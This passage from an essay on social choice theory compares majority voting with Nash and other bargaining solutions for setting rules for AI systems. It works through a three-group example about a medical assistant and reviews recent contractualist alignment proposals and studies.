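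Supporters of X could still complain that a similar argument was available for their own rule, and they would be right, since X beats Y and Z loses to Y. Patty and Penn's approach doesn't require a unique answer, so the regulator can admit this and still claim that Y is legitimate. The losers get an explanation they can check and a guarantee that some bad options are excluded. Whether this satisfies them depends on whether they accept the principle. It matters a great deal that the regulator chooses the principle before seeing everyone's rankings, because a regulator who has seen them could probably find a principle to suit a favourite rule.

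### An equal say

Some philosophers think a vote has authority because it gives people equal power over the decision. Mackie cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who says a vote gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with giving everyone else's view the same weight. On this account, a voter who ignores the result because she disagrees with it treats her own view as worth more than other people's. A coin toss would also treat everyone equally, but it would give no weight to anyone's view.

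Lafont (2020) notes in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that Niko Kolodny distinguishes correspondence from contributory influence, both of which people may want from a decision. G2 has correspondence if the rule turns out to be Y, and contributory influence if its choice of Y counts towards the result. People can have correspondence by luck, because a developer happens to share their tastes, and they can have influence and still lose. Even when majorities cycle, each person can have an equal influence on which rule wins.

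Riker's other charges threaten this view more. An official who controls the agenda has far more influence than an ordinary voter, and a strategic voter who knows how the others will vote may too. Mackie thinks such cases are too rare to make voting unequal in general. A supporter of equal say can also reply that these cases are reasons to give people more equal access to the agenda and to information. The complaint about agenda control makes most sense if equal influence matters.

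The 40 people who always lose are a harder case, because each of them already has as much say as each of the other 60. Dowding proposed protecting some of the teetotal theologians' interests with rights that no vote can override. Another possibility is to make the majority compromise with the minority, which a bargaining formula is designed to do.

### Which views would accept a bargained rule

| Source of the vote's value | Would a bargained rule do? | Condition |
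|---|---|---|
| Removing bad officials | Yes | Voters can remove the officials who adopt it |
| Evidence of what is right | Sometimes | The bargain is better evidence than a vote would be |
| Shifting majorities | Yes | The losers have a real chance to reopen it |
| Control by several majorities | Only alongside a vote | Any majority can reject or replace it |
| Reasons that fit a principle | Yes | The principle behind the formula is public beforehand |
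| An equal say | Rarely without a vote | Each person has equal influence over the bargain or the method |

On the epistemic view, the choice between bargaining and voting depends largely on the question being decided. If people want to know whether warnings reduce the harm done by a medical assistant, a Nash calculation doesn't help, because the amount G1 would gain from X is not evidence that X is safer. But Cohen defined the standard by an ideal procedure of deliberation or collective choice. If the question is how to divide the burdens of a rule fairly, that procedure might itself be a bargain, and a good bargaining formula could then come closer to it than a majority vote.

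Patty and Penn's view is probably the most compatible with bargaining, since the axioms behind a bargaining formula can serve as the stated principle. Someone who gets less than she hoped for can at least look up the reason.

The equal-say view supports bargaining much less, particularly when the bargain is a calculation that nobody took part in. Suppose a developer predicts everyone's utilities from their past behaviour and applies the Nash formula. People might like the resulting rule very much, but they would have had no influence over it. Negotiation between elected representatives would come closer to what the view requires, provided each group's weight reflected its size. If G1 had a thousand members and G2 had a million, giving each group one seat would give a member of G1 a thousand times the say of a member of G2.

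Ingham's view excludes any bargain that a majority can't undo. If every party has to consent to a change, a single group can keep the old rule even when everyone else wants to change it. A community could avoid this by voting to adopt a bargaining formula and keeping the power to drop it by another vote. The members of G2 would then have had a say in the method even if they disliked the rule it produced.

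## The case for replacing votes with a bargaining solution

If there is no popular will, a rule for AI cannot get its authority by matching one. Contractarians think it never needed to, because they justify rules by agreement. In their view, a rule binds people because each of them has reason, judging by her own interests, to accept it. A bargaining formula can then be seen as an attempt to calculate what separate parties would agree to. The idea is much older than its use in AI, and some who developed it thought well of voting.

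### Buchanan's denial of a social preference

Buchanan published *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) three years after Arrow published his theorem. He thought Arrow's readers were holding voting to the wrong standard. According to the Public Choice Society (2024), they took Arrow to have shown that democracy, understood as majority voting, could not work. Buchanan wrote that voting and the market both rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek). *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the book he later wrote with Gordon Tullock, likewise treats individuals as the only real decision-makers.

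Riker started from much the same premise, that a society does not have preferences, and came to distrust votes on policy. Buchanan, as the economics site Econlib (2013) notes, came to trust them more because he preferred shifting majorities to a permanent one. So the premise does not by itself favour a bargaining formula over a vote. A contractarian also has to explain why agreement matters and what is given up to reach it.

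### The price of unanimous consent

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock imagined a person choosing how a group will make its decisions before she knows which side she will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, she weighs external costs and decision costs. External costs are what she expects to suffer when other people decide against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero only under unanimity, when she can block anything. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They climb steeply near unanimity, because the others then need each person's consent, and anyone can hold out for a better deal.

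Here is how the choice might look for a board of five, with invented numbers.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external costs are six times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 146 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 19 | 44 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Someone choosing a voting rule would pick a simple majority for ordinary decisions but insist on unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm her. Buchanan and Tullock thought that changes to people's established rights, especially property rights, were decisions that could do such harm.

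Unanimity remained their test of whether a change benefits everyone. *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If the smoke does more harm than it would cost to prevent, the residents can pay for the equipment and everyone can gain, so some version of the deal should win everyone's consent. An economist's claim that a policy would benefit everyone is a hypothesis, and the test is whether people agree to the policy. They added that people might unanimously adopt majority rule for ordinary decisions, since each expects to win some votes and lose others. A majority vote on the medical assistant could therefore rest on earlier unanimous consent.

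If a computer could use a formula to work out the terms on which everyone would settle, people might get much of the protection of unanimity without the haggling. The decision cost in the last row of the table would fall from 40 to nearly nothing. But the formula also removes the veto that made the external cost zero. Somebody who dislikes the result can't refuse it, so her protection depends on whether the calculation is right about what she would have accepted. Under Buchanan and Tullock's own test, the result is a hypothesis until people agree to it.

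The philosopher David Gauthier applied the approach to morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that rational people pursuing their own interests would bargain to set constraints on how they pursue them, and he derived moral constraints from that bargain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Gauthier for the view that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position, given some further conditions of symmetry. The starting position matters because someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also gains, compared with being shot. AI researchers have mostly turned to Nash's bargaining principle, which differs from Gauthier's.

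### The medical assistant with utilities

John Nash set out the bargaining problem in 1950. Write *u*ᵢ for party *i*'s utility from an outcome and *d*ᵢ for its utility from the default. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the default, the Nash solution picks the one with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Suppose that if the three groups fail to agree, the developer will release the medical assistant with no rule. Every group likes this outcome least and gives it a utility of 0. Their utilities for the three rules are as follows.

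| Rule | G1 | G2 | G3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (refusal) | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Y (warnings) | 6 | 8 | 2 | 96 |
| Z (clinician sign-off) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 84 |

The groups rank the rules exactly as before, so the majorities still go round in a circle. The Nash solution is Y. (This leaves out lotteries, such as tossing a coin between Y and Z. They would enlarge the feasible set and could change the answer.)

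Each rule has a single product (96 for Y, 84 for Z and 60 for X), so ranking the rules by product can't create a cycle. A regulator who compared the rules two at a time by their products would end up with Y in any order, so controlling the order would bring no advantage.

Any method that gives each option a single score never produces a cycle, and some voting methods, such as the Borda count, do this. In this example the Borda count gives all three rules the same score, and the utilities add a way to break the tie.

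Two thirds of the people still prefer X to Y. The formula simply doesn't treat that as a reason to choose X.

### Nash's axioms

Nash defended multiplying gains with a set of axioms. In the version below, *S* is the set of feasible outcomes, each written as a list of gains over the default, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and *F*(*S*) is the outcome the solution picks from *S*.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
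|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No feasible outcome is better for everyone than the one picked | If *x* ∈ *F*(*S*), no *y* ∈ *S* has *y*ᵢ > *x*ᵢ for every *i* |
| Symmetry | If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, swapping them in a picked outcome gives another picked outcome | If *S* is symmetric and *x* ∈ *F*(*S*), every reordering of *x* is in *F*(*S*) |
| Scale invariance | Measuring one party's utility in different units makes no difference | For any positive *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *F*(*aS*) = *aF*(*S*), where *a* multiplies each party's gains by its own *a*ᵢ |
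| Independence | Removing options that the solution did not pick changes nothing | If *T* ⊆ *S* and *F*(*S*) ∩ *T* is not empty, then *F*(*T*) = *F*(*S*) ∩ *T* |

Nash allowed lotteries. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura (2025) give a version that works without them and sketch why the axioms lead to a product. Together with efficiency and a technical continuity condition, independence implies that the solution always picks the highest outcome in one consistent ranking. Scale invariance means that multiplying a party's gains by a constant doesn't change this ranking. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the only rankings that meet this condition order outcomes by a weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains. Symmetry makes the weights equal. A sum of logarithms is largest where the product is largest, which gives Nash's formula.

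The medical example shows the same thing without logarithms. Z gives gains of (3, 4, 7), while an imaginary rule that doubles G1's gain and halves G3's gives (6, 4, 3.5).

1. Multiply all of G1's numbers by 7 and all of G3's by 6. The two rules become (21, 4, 42) and (42, 4, 21), which are mirror images, so symmetry ranks them equally.
2. By scale invariance, the original two rules must also rank equally.
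3. Do the same again, doubling G2's gain and halving G3's. Z is now level with (6, 8, 1.75).
4. Y gives (6, 8, 2). That is the same for G1 and G2 and better for G3, so Y ranks above Z.

The same kind of trade makes X rank equally with (6, 8, 1.25). Each trade leaves the product unchanged, so the product determines the ranking.

### Nash's independence and Arrow's

Nash's independence axiom and Arrow's independence condition have almost the same name, and it is easy to assume that they say the same thing. Nash's is about changing the menu while everyone's utilities stay fixed. If lawyers struck Z from the list, the solution would still be Y, by 96 to 60. This is the same idea as contraction consistency, which Mackie thought people had confused with Arrow's condition. (To add to the confusion, economists call one version of Nash's axiom "Arrow's choice axiom", after a separate paper that Arrow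 wrote in 1959.)

Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's preferences while the options stay fixed, and Nash's formula violates it. Suppose G1 comes to dislike warnings more, so that its gain from Y falls from 6 to 3.5. G1 still ranks the rules X, Y, Z, and nobody's ranking of any pair has changed. But Y's product falls to 56, below X's 60, so the formula now ranks X above Y.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when utilities record how strongly each person feels, if nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Nash's formula avoids this problem by measuring every option against the default, which gives each party a fixed zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the default, which somebody has to choose.

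Nakada and Nakamura think Nash's independence axiom is too demanding in some cases. They imagine a choice between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a much higher total. An arbitrator finds the two incomparable and accepts both. Then a new outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but not comparable with the unequal one. It would be natural to accept the new outcome and the unequal one, and drop the original equal one. The axiom forbids this, because if the unequal outcome is still acceptable, the original equal one must be too.

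Replacing the axiom with weaker ones gives a family of "coarse" solutions, which can accept several outcomes at once. At one extreme, the solution rejects an outcome only if another is better for everybody. In the medical example, it accepts all three rules.

### What a formula offers that a vote does not

The best argument for bargaining starts from Riker's scepticism. Nobody can say what the people want from the medical assistant, but it is possible, at least in principle, to say what each group wants and how much. Bargaining uses this information, so it can usually give a definite answer where the rankings give none, without claiming to have discovered a collective preference. Advocates can also say that it takes account of how strongly people feel and leaves every party better off than no agreement would.

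The Nash solution does give a definite answer, provided we accept all four axioms and have numbers for the groups' gains. It also takes the intensity of preferences into account. Warnings (Y) win only if G1's gain from them is above 5.25. Below that, the product of gains for Y falls under 84 and the Nash solution becomes clinician sign-off.

The formula also does this without comparing one group's feelings with another's. If the regulator added the utilities instead, X would win with 17, against 16 for Y and 14 for Z. But if G3 reported its utilities on a scale ten times as large, the sums would be 71, 34 and 77, and Z would win. The products would all become ten times larger, so Y would still win.

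All three groups prefer all three rules to the default, so any vote among these rules would also have left everyone better off. The promise that everybody gains from a bargain is therefore less impressive here than it sounds. But a bargain can stop a majority from taking nearly all of the gain. The 60 people who rank the rules X, Y, Z outvote the 40 who rank them Z, Y, X every time. Suppose the larger group gains 10, 8 and 1 from X, Y and Z, and the smaller group gains 1, 8 and 10. The majority will choose X by any ordinary vote, though it would gain almost as much from Y.

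A weighted Nash solution raises each group's gain to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. X then scores 10^0.6 × 1^0.4, or about 4.0, while Y scores 8 and Z about 2.5. The minority gets a compromise that it could never have won in a vote. A poor compromise would still lose. If both groups gained only 3 from Y, it would score 3 and X would win. This seems to me the strongest point in favour of bargaining, and it doesn't depend on cycles, because the majority's preferences here are consistent.

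The claim that bargaining does without a collective will needs qualifying. Nakada and Nakamura show that anyone who accepts Nash's axioms is choosing as if from a single consistent ranking of outcomes, which is very close to what populists hoped a vote would reveal. A contractarian can fairly answer that this ranking is a tool for settling disputes and that nobody has to believe it describes what the people want, but a defender of the Borda count could say the same. Buchanan might also have asked why the ranking should be consistent, since he saw no reason to expect a society's choices to be.

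### Proposals that appeal to agreement

Not all AI researchers who favour contractarian ideas want a formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who don't use one, argue against building AI to satisfy the sum of everyone's preferences. A well-known theoretical defence of that approach is the economist John Harsanyi's proof that if the AI and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the AI must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities.

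Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often can't rank every pair of options, that comparing utilities between people needs a further moral argument, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner for all humanity. They want the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, suited to its role. These standards need not follow the majority. For instance, copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

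Bargaining solutions also specify what happens if people can't agree. If each party's system has little effect on the others, each can have its own. G2 could use a medical assistant that gives warnings, and G3 could use one that waits for a clinician. Only G1's objection to machines in medicine would then remain unresolved. People can easily miss this option when they are asked to choose among three rules.

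Some of their objections apply to Nash's formula as well. A member of G1 may know that she prefers warnings to clinician sign-off but not know whether her gain from warnings is 6 or 3.5. Negotiators can settle on a rule without that number, but the formula requires it, and in this example the two values lead to different rules.

### Proposals that use Nash's formula

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, adopt the Nash product as one way to measure how close a decision comes to an ideal agreement. Since working out the ideal agreement usually takes too many resources, they want AI systems to approximate it. A system might follow an existing rule in routine cases and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. They give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed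 to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that understood the rule's purpose could recognise an exception.

Their formal proposal is to choose the method with the highest expected value of the Nash product minus the cost of using that method. This loses scale invariance, one of the formula's main advantages, because the choice can now depend on the units in which a group reports its utilities. Suppose a simulated negotiation would find Y, with a product of 96, at a cost of 20, while a simple rule would find Z, with a product of 84, at a cost of 2. The simple rule wins by 82 to 76. If G1 now reports its utilities on a scale twice as large, the products double but the costs don't, and the simulation wins by 172 to 166.

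Levine and colleagues tested the general idea on four language models. They developed their prompts on 130 cases and then used 240 new ones of a kind that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of the new cases, the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everybody, including the person it protected. The models received one of four instructions:

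- give a simple judgement;
- apply the relevant rules;
- simulate a negotiation between the people affected;
- decide first whether to use rules or a simulated negotiation.

Applying rules took little compute and worked well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two and was usually accurate.

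These results show that a prompt can change how a model reasons. They provide much less evidence about whether bargaining gives good answers, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves according to the contractualist ideal. The test also had little to do with replacing votes, and the researchers suggest that AI systems could take many of their rules directly from democratic processes.

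In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues against aligning powerful AI to the values of whoever builds it, partly because a single mistaken moral theory might then control everything. He favours something like Nash bargaining, in which people rate outcomes and the outcome whose ratings have the highest product wins.

### Whether people prefer products to sums

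Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals. They told participants how much each proposal would help three groups of equal size, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. Other versions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts of the sums, the products or both.

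In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product favoured different proposals in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, or 0.8 per cent. Each version of the survey collected 216 responses to scenarios of this kind.

| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| With charts | 145 to 165 (67–76%) | 24 to 38 (11–18%) |

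The charts don't seem to have created the preference for the product, since people favoured it even when they saw only the chart designed to represent sums. But people who saw only numbers found the task hard. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, they picked it in just 56 of 132 responses, or 42 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The main scenarios are a narrow test of whether people prefer the product to the sum. With equal groups and only those three values, the sum and the product rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and the other gives everybody 51. The sums are 203 and 153, and the products are 10,201 and 132,651. So participants were deciding whether to leave one group with almost nothing so that the other two could have about twice as much, and the words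 "best compromise" may have nudged them towards the even split. But Moore and colleagues found the same tendency with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, where the two methods disagreed about 17 per cent of the time. The product also did better than a formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality and one that counts only the benefit to the worst-off group.

Participants in the study did not compare a product with a vote. But most of them rejected a proposal that gave one of the three groups almost nothing, even though it would have won by two to one if the groups had voted in their own interests. This is decent evidence that people don't regard whatever a self-interested majority wants as a fair compromise, but it isn't evidence that they would accept a calculation in place of a ballot, especially if the calculation went against them.

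### A vote followed by a bargain

*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, combines voting and bargaining. It proposes a contract for AI systems whose errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others. The contract has three negotiable terms: how large a disparity to allow, how much weight to give to harm, and how much accuracy to give up. In the paper's preferred method, the stakeholders' median position first narrows the range, and Nash bargaining then settles the terms.

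The paper reports simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. The combined method reached agreement in every round and scored 4.06 for total satisfaction, against 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. A unanimity rule never reached agreement, as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nash bargaining, because the score is a sum and Nash's formula maximises a product. But taking the median is essentially a vote, and a good one if preferences are single-peaked, so the result gives little support for doing away with voting.

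### What these proposals are arguing against

None of these proposals rests on Riker's argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to criticising votes. They point out that a common way of training chatbots on many people's judgements is equivalent to a Borda count, and they worry that majorities may overlook harm to minorities. But they mainly criticise adding up everyone's preferences, which is also the method Moore and colleagues compare with the Nash product. Moore and colleagues mention strategic manipulation of votes but do not pursue it. Levine and colleagues are mostly concerned with the effort needed to work out an agreement.

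*Bargaining Over Bias* starts from the complaint that designers nearly always set the terms of fairness alone, and John similarly worries about builders imposing their own values. Both are good reasons to give other people a say, but voting would also give them one.

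## Whether bargaining outcomes depend as much on method and defaults

The Nash solution for the medical assistant was warnings (Y). The three groups' gains were 10, 1 and 6 under refusal (X); 6, 8 and 2 under warnings; and 3, 4 and 7 under clinician sign-off (Z). Riker's charge of arbitrariness applies to bargaining too if another formula or another default would pick a different rule for the same groups.

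### What removes the cycle

As Sen showed, the utilities aren't enough on their own to end the majority cycle, even though they carry more information than rankings do. Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's result would also hold for the utilities that economists infer from people's choices between gambles. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for cases where the group's preferences can't jump when its members' preferences change only slightly, and showed that the conjecture is false without that condition.

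Part of the trouble is that such utilities have no natural zero, just as zero degrees Celsius is not an absence of heat. Adding 100 to all of G1's numbers doesn't change its preferences. But a formula that multiplied the raw numbers would then score X at 660, Y at 1,696 and Z at 2,884, and so switch from Y to Z. Nash's formula would make the same choice as before, because G1's default also rises by 100 and its gains stay the same.

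The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists three kinds of extra information, each of which is enough to escape Arrow's theorem: a zero point that means something for everybody, a way to compare one person's gains with another's, and a way to compare how well off different people are. A default supplies a zero point, and much of what people might attribute to bargaining comes from that zero point.

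A ballot can also supply reference points. In score voting, each voter gives every option a number from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. Suppose each group gives 1 to its favourite rule and 0 to its least favourite, and honestly scores the remaining rule in between. X then wins with 1.80 points, against 1.43 each for Y and Z. This avoids a cycle without anyone having to bargain or choose a default.

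The underlying method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. According to *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved that it is the only method that satisfies a particular set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. It makes the strong moral assumption that the distance between the best and worst options matters equally for everyone, so a patient whose life depends on quick advice counts for no more than somebody mildly curious about a rash.

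Bargaining avoids cycles because it asks people how much they care and measures their answers from fixed points, which other methods can also do.

### The same gains, three winners

Several formulas are defensible ways to find a fair compromise. One of them, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, compares what each party gets with the most it could have hoped for. In the medical example, that maximum is 10 for G1, 8 for G2 and 7 for G3.

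| What the method maximises | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 17 | 16 | 14 | X |
| Product of gains (Nash) | 60 | 96 | 84 | Y |
| Smallest gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | Z |
| Smallest share of the best possible gain (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Z |

Every rule wins under at least one method, just as A, B and C each won an election with the same 100 voters. Some margins are also tiny. Z beats Y on the Kalai-Smorodinsky comparison by 0.300 to 0.286, and utility estimates are unlikely to be nearly that precise.

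The Kalai-Smorodinsky row slightly adapts the original theory. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, considered only two parties, and their solution gives both the same share. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended it to more parties. With three separate rules and no lotteries, equal shares are usually impossible, so the table shows the rule that gives the worst-placed group the largest share. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex bargaining problems*, survey versions of these solutions for sets of options like this.

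People can choose between the four methods by asking which axioms they accept. Three axioms are enough to tell any two of the methods apart.

| Method | One group's units make no difference | Removing a losing option makes no difference | Helping the worse-off always justifies the cost to the better-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smallest gain | No | Yes | Yes |
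| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | No |

The product satisfies scale invariance, the axiom about units, but the sum and the smallest gain don't. If G3 reports its utilities on a scale ten times as large, the smallest gains become 1, 6 and 3, and the smallest-gain method selects Y instead of Z. The product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still select the same options as before.

The axiom in the last column, which economists call Hammond equity, distinguishes maximising the sum of gains from maximising the smallest gain. Suppose a change helps one person and hurts another, who remains better off than the first, and affects nobody else. Hammond equity favours the change however small the benefit and however large the loss. Many people would accept such a change if the loss were small but not if it were enormous, so neither method is obviously right.

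The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ over the middle column. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that both satisfy Nash's three axioms other than independence. Among solutions that do, only Nash's satisfies independence, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity, which roughly requires that a party not lose out when its opportunities improve.

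An example with two parties shows why someone might prefer monotonicity. Suppose they can have (100, 0), (75, 75) or (0, 100), or any lottery between these. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick (75, 75). Then (100, 70) also becomes available. Whatever the first party gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. The Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the second party loses 5 even though its opportunities improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 77.

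The second party can reasonably complain about Nash here, but a defender of Nash can answer that the first party's gain of 25 is a lot to give up to spare the second a loss of 5. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves versions of the claim that Nash's formula is a compromise between the sum and equality that leans towards the sum. In the medical example, the formula picks Y, which comes second on both the sum and the smallest gain.

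The differences can be much smaller when the parties are dividing something up. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) give an example in which one party's utility rises in proportion to its share, while the other's rises steeply at first and then levels off. The first party would get 78 per cent under the sum, 71 per cent under Nash and 65 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Moore and colleagues also found that the sum and the product usually favoured the same health proposal. A supporter of bargaining can therefore borrow Mackie's reply to Riker, that reasonable methods mostly agree. But it would be odd to accept that reply for bargaining and reject it for voting.

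### A preference for tossing coins

Asking which formula a rational and impartial arbitrator would use does not settle the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, because Peitler and Schlag prove that no arbitrator who is rational in the sense of expected utility theory could use either one.

Their proof uses a bargain between two people. One outcome gives everything to the first person, another gives everything to the second, and lotteries are available.

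1. The problem is symmetric, so both solutions give each person an expected utility of one half.
2. A coin toss between the two outcomes does this, so the arbitrator must prefer the toss to either outcome.
3. In expected utility theory, someone who prefers a toss between two prizes to the first prize must prefer the second prize to the first.
4. By the same reasoning, someone who prefers the toss to the second prize must prefer the first prize to the second. The arbitrator can't do both.

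The same thing happens with the medical assistant. A coin toss between refusal and warnings gives the groups expected gains of 8, 4.5 and 4. Their product is 144, so Nash's formula ranks the toss above warnings (96) and refusal (60).

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. Nakada and Nakamura showed that the Nash solution follows a single consistent ranking of outcomes. But it violates a condition on how preferences over lotteries relate to preferences over their prizes. A fair-minded parent with one ticket and two children might violate it too, by preferring a coin toss to giving the ticket to either child, because the toss gives both a chance. Peitler and Schlag think the group should be rational in the same way as its members. If someone doesn't share this view, the proof gives them little reason to abandon the Nash solution.

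The choice of method also matters under Peitler and Schlag's standard. By Harsanyi's theorem, an arbitrator who meets that standard and respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the theorem leaves open how to choose the weights. With equal weights, X wins the medical example. If G2's weight doubles, Y wins by 24 to 18. If G3's weight is five times that of each other group, Z wins by 42 to 41.

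Peitler and Schlag choose the weights as relative utilitarianism does, by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. They offer two versions, one that takes the best and worst from only the available options and another that takes them from every option that could conceivably have been available.

An example they take from David Pearce shows why the second might be better. Five kindergarten children must get either x or y. Four prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. With just two options, rescaling counts every child's preference equally, so x wins four to one. If the arbitrator also considers options in which one of the other children dies, the difference of one toy shrinks to almost nothing and y wins.

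Those extra options are unavailable and serve only to help measure how much the children care. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each decision can justify almost any choice, which is the same worry Riker had about agendas.

### The choice of default

The Nash solution depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't agree. Suppose G3 could buy a rival medical assistant, which would raise its default, the value it gets without an agreement, from 0 to 1. The products for X, Y and Z become 50, 48 and 72, and the solution moves from Y to Z. Z wins once G3's default exceeds one third, on a scale where its favourite rule is worth 7.

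Now suppose G3's default is 0 again, but G1's is 4 because existing law would give it some protection from medical AI if talks failed. Z is worth only 3 to G1, so G1 would rather have no agreement. X now beats Y by 36 to 32.

Nobody's opinion of the three rules changes in either case, but the group with the better fallback gets its favourite. Theorists generally think a solution should behave this way. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution to Nash Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution in which a party gets more when its default improves and the others' stay the same, and he described this as intuitive.

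Giving better terms to people with better fallbacks is intuitive in a wage negotiation, since somebody with another job offer has good reason to refuse low pay. It is less attractive as a way to choose rules for medical AI. People without a doctor may gain the most from an AI assistant, but lacking a doctor also gives them the worst fallback and therefore the least bargaining power.

An AI rule has at least three plausible defaults: no deployment, the developer's current policy, and whatever existing law requires. Suppose people value having no assistant about as much as having one that refuses to give advice. Suppose also that the developer currently uses warnings and the law requires clinician sign-off.

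| Default | Utilities of G1, G2 and G3 | Who would block any change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 10, 1, 6 | G1 | No medical advice, as under X |
| The developer's current policy | 6, 8, 2 | G2 | Y |
| Existing law | 3, 4, 7 | G3 | Z |

Whoever chooses the default here chooses the rule, because each default is some group's favourite, and that group would lose from any change, even a lottery that mixes in another rule. The regulator in the voting example had the same power, since whichever option entered last won. The formula worked earlier only because the default was a release with no rule, which every group liked least.

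The three groups could try to bargain over the default, but then they would need to know what happens if that bargain fails. Eventually somebody has to set a default by other means, such as a vote, a court ruling or a decision by the developer.

Software doesn't remove the dependence on defaults. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained an AI system to propose agreements close to the Nash solution. In their tests, every proposal gave each party at least its default, and on artificial data the system reached 99.45 per cent of the best possible Nash product. But the parties' defaults were among the inputs. If a developer enters a default that favours itself, a more accurate system will only produce proposals closer to the Nash solution for that default.

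### Adding and leaving out options

Adding losing options, as the caterer did to swing the Borda count, never changes the Nash solution while the default stays the same, but it can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose someone proposes a fourth rule worth 20 to G1 and nothing to G2 or G3. It has no chance of winning, but it raises G1's highest possible gain from 10 to 20. This cuts G1's share under Z from 0.30 to 0.15, while the smallest share under Y is still 0.29. The solution therefore moves from Z to Y and G1's gain rises from 3 to 6, which gives G1 a good reason to propose extreme rules that cannot win.

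A defender of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could say the change is fair, because a party that gives up a bigger opportunity makes a bigger sacrifice. The economist William Thomson made a similar point against Nash's axiom, in a passage that Nakada and Nakamura quote. He asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a party if the loss of some options mainly hurts that party's prospects. This seems fair if the lost options were real possibilities, but much less so if one side invented them to improve its position.

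Score voting has a related weakness. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, following Arrow, that under relative utilitarianism, adding an option that is worse for everybody than an existing one can change the result. Suppose the fourth rule is worth −10, 1 and 2 to the three groups, so everyone prefers Z to it. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between G1's scores for the original rules. X and Y now get 1.80 points each, and Z wins with 2.08.

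Nash's formula still gives power to anyone who can keep a good option off the list, because it can't select a rule the regulator never considers. A rule worth 5 to every group, for example, would have a product of 125 and beat Y. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and smallest-gain methods would choose it too, which suggests that disagreements between methods are often worst when nobody has thought of a good compromise.

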